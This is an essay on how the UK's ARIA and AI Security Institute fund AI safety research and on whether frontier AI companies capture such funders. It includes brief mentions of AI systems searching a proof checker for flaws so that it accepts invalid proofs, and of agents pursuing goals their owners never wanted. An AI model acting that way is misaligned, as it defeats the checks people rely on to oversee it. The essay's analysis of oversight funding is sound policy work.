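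- SSH, the standard method for logging in to a distant server, runs on almost all the world's servers. One flaw could expose millions of machines, but each company that depends on SSH can wait for somebody else to improve it. A verified version would be much closer to the public goods that investors neglect.

Some of ARIA's other targets are also hard to sell, including the small program that checks proofs. If AI systems search this program for flaws, they may find a way to make it accept an invalid proof, and every guarantee that relies on it would then be worthless.

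Safeguarded AI has moved less far from alignment than its new slogans suggest, because the gatekeeper was meant to restrict what AI could do, not to give it good aims. A secure container for AI agents does some of the same job. But the new programme relies more on other people's alignment research, and funds little of its own. Ammann says the agents' potential contribution depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and asks whether frontier models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

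The evidence for changing the method was good. ARIA has given less evidence that cybersecurity still passes ARIA's own test, which is that the work would be unlikely to succeed without ARIA. It could publish whether each of the eight projects passes, and who else each team had asked for money.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's second programme in the same research area, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal with one another securely on people's behalf, according to the agency's *Funded projects*. For example, a shop's agent might need to confirm that a buyer's agent has enough money without seeing the buyer's bank balance.

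Seven of its first teams are building tools and two are working on theory. One tooling team is embedding watermarks in robots' movements, which could help identify the control software a robot is running. Another is developing agents that examine security protocols for flaws. The theorists are studying AI models that give a checkable proof with each answer, an idea close to the original gatekeeper. The work is open source by default, and other participants will try to defeat the tools in a public contest.

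The programme is partly work on multi-agent safety, which Delaney and Guest identify as a neglected area. But companies that want agents to buy and sell will pay for some of the same security, so the case for public money is strongest for the theory and the shared standards. Most of the tools protect agents from unknown parties, but an agent that deals securely with others may still pursue something its owner never wanted.

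ARIA's two programmes together come to about £109 million, nearly 14 percent of the £800 million the government first promised the agency. This is a far larger share than AI Forge gets at DARPA. A small civilian agency can therefore make AI safety one of its main subjects, even if its idea of safety changes.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests AI models itself and advises ministers, so it does not fit the definition of an innovation agency. It is still a useful comparison with ARIA because it funded outside researchers in the same country over the same period, used expert reviewers where ARIA relied on a programme director, and kept alignment as its explicit aim. The comparison is imperfect because ARIA is one of the 16 funders of the institute's Alignment Project.

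The project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice.

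The project funded 60 proposals, which was 59 percent of the shortlist and at most 7.5 percent of all applications. New partners had meanwhile raised the total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at that average would have cost another £18.5 million, slightly more than ARIA had set aside for its non-profit. That is the most that a larger budget could usefully have spent on the shortlist, because the reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of those proposals.

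OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total and enough for 12 projects of average cost. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the money funded additional proposals that had already passed review, and that it did not influence the selection.

Several of the funded projects would offer investors little. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what those systems should remember or forget. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Like the gatekeeper, this system separates finding an answer from checking it, but its parts communicate in ordinary language and do not produce mathematical proofs.

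Another project has more commercial potential. Two Stanford physicists are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to model design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, frontier companies will want it for reasons unrelated to safety, and the project could speed up AI development.

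The coalition also partly addresses the tendency of national agencies to undervalue benefits abroad. The Canadian research institute Amii (2026) reported that two of its researchers would receive their grants through a Canadian programme. Canada can pay its own researchers while everyone shares the results, so no single country has to bear the whole cost of work that benefits them all.

In *Grants*, which covers an earlier scheme, the AI Security Institute told applicants for awards of up to £200,000 to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The five criteria it listed for the first stage of the Alignment Project do not include this requirement. Charities might have paid for some of the project's work anyway, and several were already in the coalition.

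### The second round

When the AI Security Institute announced the awards in February 2026, it promised to open applications for another round that summer. In a later notice in *The Alignment Project*, the institute says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants.

The notice gives no reason. Assessing 800 applications and coaching 101 teams must have taken a lot of staff time, and a new round might have needed new commitments from many of the 16 funders. The government was also giving more attention to cyber defence and to incidents caused by AI agents. Any of these could have contributed, but the institute has published nothing showing which did.

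The 60 funded projects keep their grants. The delay is worse for the more than 700 applicants who were rejected, some of whom may have spent months improving their proposals for a summer round. It could also affect funded teams. A team that gets a promising result in early 2027 may need more money within weeks to keep its engineers, and a general academic grant may not pay for them or for enough computing time.

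ARIA's teams have been more certain of their funding than the AI Security Institute's teams, but less certain of the purpose of their work. ARIA committed £59 million until the end of 2027 and has kept its programme going, but changed the programme's purpose. The Institute kept its purpose but did not repeat its programme. Neither has yet funded the same alignment problem for more than about two years.

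The government may create new demand for ARIA's original idea. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office promised to support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Dalrymple had hoped that countries would one day use the programme's open tools to check one another's AI in a similar way. The government has not yet said how much it will spend or who will receive the money.

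## Whether these agencies avoid capture by industry

A public agency that wants to check an AI company's claims usually needs that company's help, and may also accept its money. Both give the company a way to influence what the agency funds.

### Five routes to influence

A company can sway an innovation agency without bribing anyone or breaking a law. It can do so by five main routes:

- agenda-setting, when companies help choose the problems before researchers can apply;
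- movement of staff, when a programme manager comes from a company or hopes to work for one next;
- financial interests, when someone who helps choose projects has money in a company that could benefit;
- dependence, when the agency's researchers need models or computers that a company can refuse to provide;
- co-funding, when a company pays part of the bill and could withhold its share next time.

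Capture is hardest to detect when industry influences which topics an agency funds. If a call for proposals covers only defences against hackers, a team that wants to test whether chatbots manipulate their users can't apply. An auditor who read every proposal could find that the agency had treated them all fairly and not notice that this topic had been excluded.

### Telling capture from expertise

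Each route to capture also has an innocent explanation. A manager who spent ten years at an AI company may favour a project out of old loyalty, or because they know which rival ideas have already failed.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a way to tell the difference. They define capture as an industry's success, through its own intent and action, in repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should supply three things:

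1. a statement of the public interest that other people could dispute and show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry wanted the shift and did enough to explain a good part of it.

Innovation agencies mostly do not regulate, but the same test works for their choice of projects.

The test for capture rules out much of the evidence people usually offer. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to become more inclined over time to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

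Bad decisions do not prove capture, because laziness, short-sightedness and incompetence can also lead an agency to favour an industry, as The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out. Accusations are even less reliable evidence. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rule-making at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to allege capture when they had not got their way. Researchers who lose a grant competition may also be more likely to allege it.

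Judging whether an agency has been captured first requires a standard for the public interest, which is difficult to set because people disagree about what the public interest in AI safety is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the purposes written into law. For a funder, the nearest equivalent is its published mission. The White House told DARPA to study interpretability, control and robustness, so dropping control research because companies disliked it would be a clear shift away from that mission.

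Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public still gains from a policy, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the policy or replaced it completely. If companies' influence cut the value of a safety programme from $100 million to $60 million, the government should reform it. If their influence produced lenient tests that caused more accidents than they prevented, the government should close it.

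### Regina Dugan and RedXDefense

The best-documented conflict of interest at DARPA involved its director. Regina Dugan had founded and run RedXDefense, a bomb-detection company that won a $1.289 million DARPA contract in 2005. She became DARPA's director in July 2009. The Pentagon's inspector general opened an investigation in 2011, after a watchdog group complained and the press reported that the company owed her $250,000.

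The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* draws on interviews with Dugan and 33 other witnesses. As director, she briefed senior defence officials on ways to defeat roadside bombs, using material from RedX's sales presentations. She kept the company's slogan and sometimes included results from field trials of its products. The inspector general concluded that she had broken the rule against using public office to endorse a product, but did not substantiate the other allegations. It found no evidence that she had asked officials to consider RedX or that her briefings had brought the company new revenue. Dugan replied that she had followed ethics advice exactly and had never made an explicit endorsement.

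RedX received $1.75 million in DARPA contracts during her tenure, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Pentagon Geek Caught in Shady Deal*. DARPA's budgets for fiscal years 2010 to 2012 totaled about $9.1 billion, so RedX's share was about 0.02 percent. This was a serious lapse by one official, but it does not show that an industry changed what DARPA funded.

The case does show a weakness in recusal, or staying out of decisions where one has a personal interest. Dugan had formally disqualified herself from matters involving RedX, but the violation concerned briefings that promoted the theory behind its products. Similarly, the founder of an interpretability company could stay out of every decision about that company and still tell the whole government that interpretability is the only route to safe AI.

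A separate audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General found that some employees of one DARPA office who had previously worked for the defence company BAE Systems had not used undue influence to win it contracts. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, which had complained about Dugan, still thought the rules were too weak. In *DOD Inspector General Report on Ex-DARPA Director Highlights Weak Ethical Oversight*, he called for stronger laws to prevent and punish conflicts of interest.

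### In-Q-Tel's trustees

In August 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection with a company In-Q-Tel had funded. In-Q-Tel had 11 trustees at the time and was investing more than $100 million a year, according to Szoldra's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*.

Some overlap is likely even without wrongdoing, because In-Q-Tel wants trustees who know the technology business. Suppose, using invented figures, that it funds 300 of the 5,000 start-ups in its field, or 6 percent, and each trustee has ties to ten of the 5,000. By chance alone, 46 percent of trustees would have a tie to at least one funded company (1 − 0.94^10). The Journal's count is therefore not enough by itself to settle the question.

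Better evidence would show whether trustees took part in decisions about their own companies, and whether those companies received funding more often than others that In-Q-Tel's specialists had rated equally highly. Outsiders could not check either point in 2016 because, according to the Journal, In-Q-Tel disclosed little about how it chose companies, never said how much it had invested and sometimes did not reveal an investment at all.

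Ronald Gilson, a Columbia law professor, told the Journal that In-Q-Tel needed expert advice but had to avoid overly close financial ties, according to Intel Today's *One Year Ago — In-Q-Tel* (2017). An AI safety funder has the same difficulty, because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them.

### Nokia's share of Finnish money

Nokia received more Tekes money than any other company between 1997 and 2007, at €133.4 million. The engineering company Metso came next with €73.1 million, according to Helsingin Sanomat (2008). Tekes's Martti af Heurlin defended the preference, saying it connected a world-class company to Finnish innovation networks.

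Nokia's share looks large or small depending on the comparison:

| Period | Public money for Nokia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | €4 million | 26% of Nokia's own research spending |
| 2000 | €8 million | 0.3% of Nokia's own research spending |
| 2012 | €15 million a year | About 2.5% of Tekes's spending |
| 2023 | €48.9 million | 12% of Business Finland's innovation funding for companies |
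| 2024 | €22.7 million | 4% of all Business Finland's funding |

*Nokia in the Finnish Innovation System* (Ali-Yrkkö and Hermans 2002), a study that Tekes helped pay for, is the source of the figures for 1980 and 2000. Ali-Yrkkö and Hermans also calculate that public money covered about 5.8 percent of research spending in the rest of Finland's private sector in 2000. Nokia therefore received much less public money relative to its research spending than other Finnish companies did.

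Tekes was also willing to act against Nokia. Research Professional News (2012) reported that the agency had halted one project in 2011 after job cuts at Nokia and threatened to withdraw more money if further cuts put other projects at risk. Nokia was weakened by then, so this was an easier test of Tekes's independence than it would have been in 2000.

More recently, Business Finland's *Companies granted EUR 416 million in innovation funding* (2024) lists a €48.9 million grant to Nokia as the largest of the year it covers. In 2024, Nokia received less than a state research centre and Aalto University, according to ArcticToday's *2024 funding granted by Business Finland was €611 million*. In June 2026, Business Finland awarded Nokia another €40 million for mobile networks and defence technology, partly by expanding a research programme that the company already ran (Nokia, 2026).

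None of this shows that Nokia turned Tekes or Business Finland away from its mission of helping Finnish companies grow. But some of the agency's research calls require universities to fit their projects to a leading company's plan. In AI safety, that rule would let a company decide how researchers study its own faults.

Companies can do as much harm by controlling results as by controlling topics. One professor told Ali-Yrkkö and Hermans about a joint project that a company had decided not to turn into a product. The company would not release the results, and some doctoral students could not continue dissertations that relied on them. A safety funder could prevent this by making the right to publish a condition of every grant.

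### Do small agencies escape?

Breznitz and Ornston (2013), in *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies*, argue that radical experiments in innovation policy are more likely at the edge of government than in a powerful central agency. An agency with little money attracts little interest from politicians and big companies. It has to look for partners others have overlooked, and because it cannot protect its successful projects from larger bodies, it has to keep finding new projects.

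In the 1970s, Finland's innovation fund, Sitra, was obscure enough to work with unconventional partners, including Nokia. After the government created Tekes in 1983, Sitra had to leave technology policy and find another role, so it helped start a Finnish venture capital industry.

Breznitz, Ornston and Samford (2018), in *Mission critical*, apply a similar argument to DARPA. They describe it as peripheral because it is small compared with the rest of the American state. They think its independence makes established industries less likely to capture it, but also increases the risk of "white elephants", expensive projects that nobody needs.

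The evidence is a comparison of eight agencies, based partly on 456 interviews. All eight were widely regarded as successful, so the comparison cannot show how often small agencies fail or fall under an industry's influence. It is better evidence for the explanation of how some agencies stayed independent than for a prediction that others will.

Breznitz and Ornston themselves expect the protection to weaken. *The Politics of Partial Success* (Breznitz and Ornston, 2018) argues that the model is less likely to work once innovation policy becomes politically prominent. *Innovative Economic Growth Policy* (Breznitz, 2026) adds that even modest agencies now attract politicians and large, established interest groups.

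AI safety programmes are unlikely to stay obscure. The White House ordered AI Forge, and frontier companies helped choose its first challenges. Even a programme with a tiny budget can matter greatly to those companies if its tests could later become a condition of selling to the government.

### Where the safeguards are weak

Fixed terms limit how long a manager can build loyalties inside an agency. They also mean every manager will soon need another job, and the best-paid AI jobs are often at frontier companies. Dugan left DARPA for Google while the inspector general was still investigating. An agency could require managers to wait a year before joining a company that their programme had affected, but some good candidates would then refuse the post.

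Open calls let outsiders compete, which makes it harder to reserve money for friends. But they don't protect against industry capture if companies have already chosen the research questions.

Audits usually come late. The inspector general's report on Dugan, the former DARPA chief, was released fifteen months after it was completed, according to Government Executive's *Former DARPA Chief Broke Ethics Rules, Watchdog Finds* (2014). She had left DARPA more than two years before the release. The inspector general made no recommendation about her because she no longer worked for the government.

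Publication is the cheapest safeguard against capture, and ARIA has the largest gap in disclosure among these agencies. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a public body's records, including emails, though the body can withhold some to protect commercial secrets. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Act, mainly to spare its small staff the work of answering requests. DARPA must answer similar requests under American law, and the AI Security Institute must answer them under British law because it is part of a government department.

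ARIA chooses to publish a good deal, including its programme plans and list of funded projects, and government auditors examine its accounts. But an agency that decides what to release can leave out the messages and meeting notes that would reveal a company's influence.

ARIA's cancelled non-profit is relevant to capture because it would have been independent of the frontier companies. Dalrymple gave a reasonable technical explanation for the cancellation, and there is no public evidence that any company asked for it, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. However, nobody outside ARIA has a right to see the correspondence that could confirm that no company did.

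### AI Forge and the Alignment Project

The companies might have captured AI Forge by influencing its agenda. They had a motive, and the workshop gave them an opportunity. Showing capture would also require evidence that they caused the list of challenges to depart from DARPA's instructions.

The published list of challenges gives some evidence against capture by industry. One challenge, diagnosing failures from outside the model, would help independent investigators more than the companies. The companies may have been pleased that the programme funds no regular public tests of their products, but the White House had not asked for such tests.

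DARPA could make it much easier to tell whether it avoids capture by industry. Before each six-monthly revision of its list of challenges, it could publish its own draft, then show which challenges it added, changed or dropped after meeting companies. It could label each suggestion as coming from industry, government or universities without naming the company. If topics that companies disliked kept disappearing, outsiders would see the pattern within two or three revisions.

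Industry could influence the Alignment Project through co-funding. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money and said its contribution paid for additional proposals that had already passed review. If reviewers had finished ranking the proposals before OpenAI's money arrived, the company could affect how many projects were funded but not which ones ranked highest. The AI Security Institute could confirm this by publishing the dates of the ranking and of OpenAI's contribution.

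Future rounds are a greater concern because the institute also tests frontier models and may want OpenAI to contribute again. Its staff would then have the same reason to soften a harsh report as staff at a laboratory that depends on the OpenAI Foundation. The institute could avoid this by accepting company money only through a fund that pays out over several years and does not let the donor withdraw.

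Frontier companies influence these programmes, but the public evidence so far does not show that they have captured them. Their influence is probably greatest over the questions DARPA asks. Capture is easier to rule out at the Alignment Project, where expert reviewers judged the proposals and most of the money came from outside these companies.

### The price of access

Defenders of close cooperation with AI companies have a strong argument. Researchers limited to weaker models cannot observe faults that appear only in the most capable ones. Companies also know which experiments are practical and which problems they have already solved privately. An agency that refused to talk to them could spend years on tests that no longer matter.

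The danger is that a company may offer access in exchange for a say in what researchers study. Suppose an agency plans ten tests of a frontier model. Eight would be worth $10 million each to the public, and the other two, which might delay the company's next release, would be worth $100 million each. The company offers full access if the agency drops those two.

If the agency accepts the bargain, the public gets $80 million worth of tests. If it refuses, its researchers must use the model sold to ordinary customers, which makes each test only 40 percent as useful. All ten tests would then be worth $112 million, so the agency should refuse. If the two awkward tests were worth only $50 million each, refusing would yield $72 million, and the agency should accept.

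Officials will rarely know these values in advance. The company often knows more, because it may have run similar tests itself. If it tries hard to remove one test from the list, the agency should take that as a sign that the test could find something important.

An agency can reduce the risk of capture by asking companies what is feasible but letting others decide what is important. It can also agree the terms of access before choosing topics, and pay for its own computing. None of this helps if a company refuses to take part. Only a law, or a large government customer that insists on testing before it buys, could then force the company to cooperate.

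### Capture by ministries and researchers

Other parts of government, as well as industry, can turn a funder away from its purpose. Singapore's research agency, A*Star, had plenty of money and a central place in government. Breznitz and colleagues describe how the country's economic development board placed its own people in A*Star's leadership and steered the agency towards what foreign multinationals wanted. In Chile, five ministers sit on the council of the development agency CORFO. Only five of the agency's 62 new funding schemes in 2016 were for new industries.

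Governments can also make a successful agency pay for their own expenses. Israel's Office of the Chief Scientist helped create the country's technology industry. The government later made the office pay for Israel's participation in European research programmes, which took a quarter of the office's budget by 2013, according to Breznitz.

AI safety funders face similar pressure. DARPA answers to a department that wants AI it can use in war. The British department that houses the AI Security Institute also tries to attract AI companies to the country, so a damaging report about a large investor could embarrass its ministers. Putting evaluation and industry promotion in separate departments would help, though both departments would still answer to the same government.

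A research community can also capture a funder, less visibly than industry can. In a field as small as alignment, the same few hundred people may design programmes, review proposals and win grants. They can reject ideas that would make their own work less important while sincerely believing that they are choosing the best proposals. An agency could add reviewers from fields such as aviation safety and medicine, who have less to gain. They would make more technical mistakes, so they would be more useful for judging whether a problem matters than whether a method will work.

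### What a captured funder would avoid

A funder under companies' influence could still support plenty of good research. It would probably favour tools that make products more reliable and defences against outside attackers. The gaps in its portfolio would be more revealing:

- tests of named models, with published results;
- attempts to repeat a company's own safety experiments;
- methods for investigating a model without its developer's help;
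- studies that could show a widely used training technique to be unsafe;
- research on how competition and investors affect companies' safety decisions.

A funder may have good reasons to leave out any one of these, but an agency that never funds any of them, despite receiving strong proposals, should have to explain why.

An outside auditor could check for capture by comparing the awards with the rejected proposals. Suppose a funder receives 300 proposals and makes 80 awards. Reviewers who do not know which proposals won judge that 60 of the 300 might be unwelcome to a frontier AI company. If those 60 are as good as the rest and the funder treats them the same way, about 16 should win. If only six win, a result that low would occur by chance less than once in 500 such competitions.

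The unwelcome proposals might be weaker, so the auditor should compare proposals with similar review scores. The auditor should also check whether reviewers with ties to companies scored the unwelcome proposals lower than other reviewers did. Even then, a gap would establish only the shift in Carpenter and Moss's test. To show capture, the auditor would also need evidence that companies had sought that shift, so the agency should keep records of its meetings with companies.

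This check needs a large programme. If a fifth of proposals were unwelcome and AI Forge made five awards, a fair selection would still have a 33 percent chance of including no unwelcome proposals. The Alignment Project's 60 awards would be enough to reveal a strong bias, and the AI Security Institute already has the rejected applications. For AI Forge, the auditor would have to combine several rounds.

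Comparing awards also misses the proposals that nobody wrote. If researchers believe that a funder will never pay for a test that embarrasses a frontier company, they will not apply. The auditor could ask researchers in confidence which projects they had decided not to propose, and compare the funder's calls for proposals with a list of needs drawn up by people with no ties to the companies. For ARIA, Parliament would also have to give the auditor access to records that the public cannot request.
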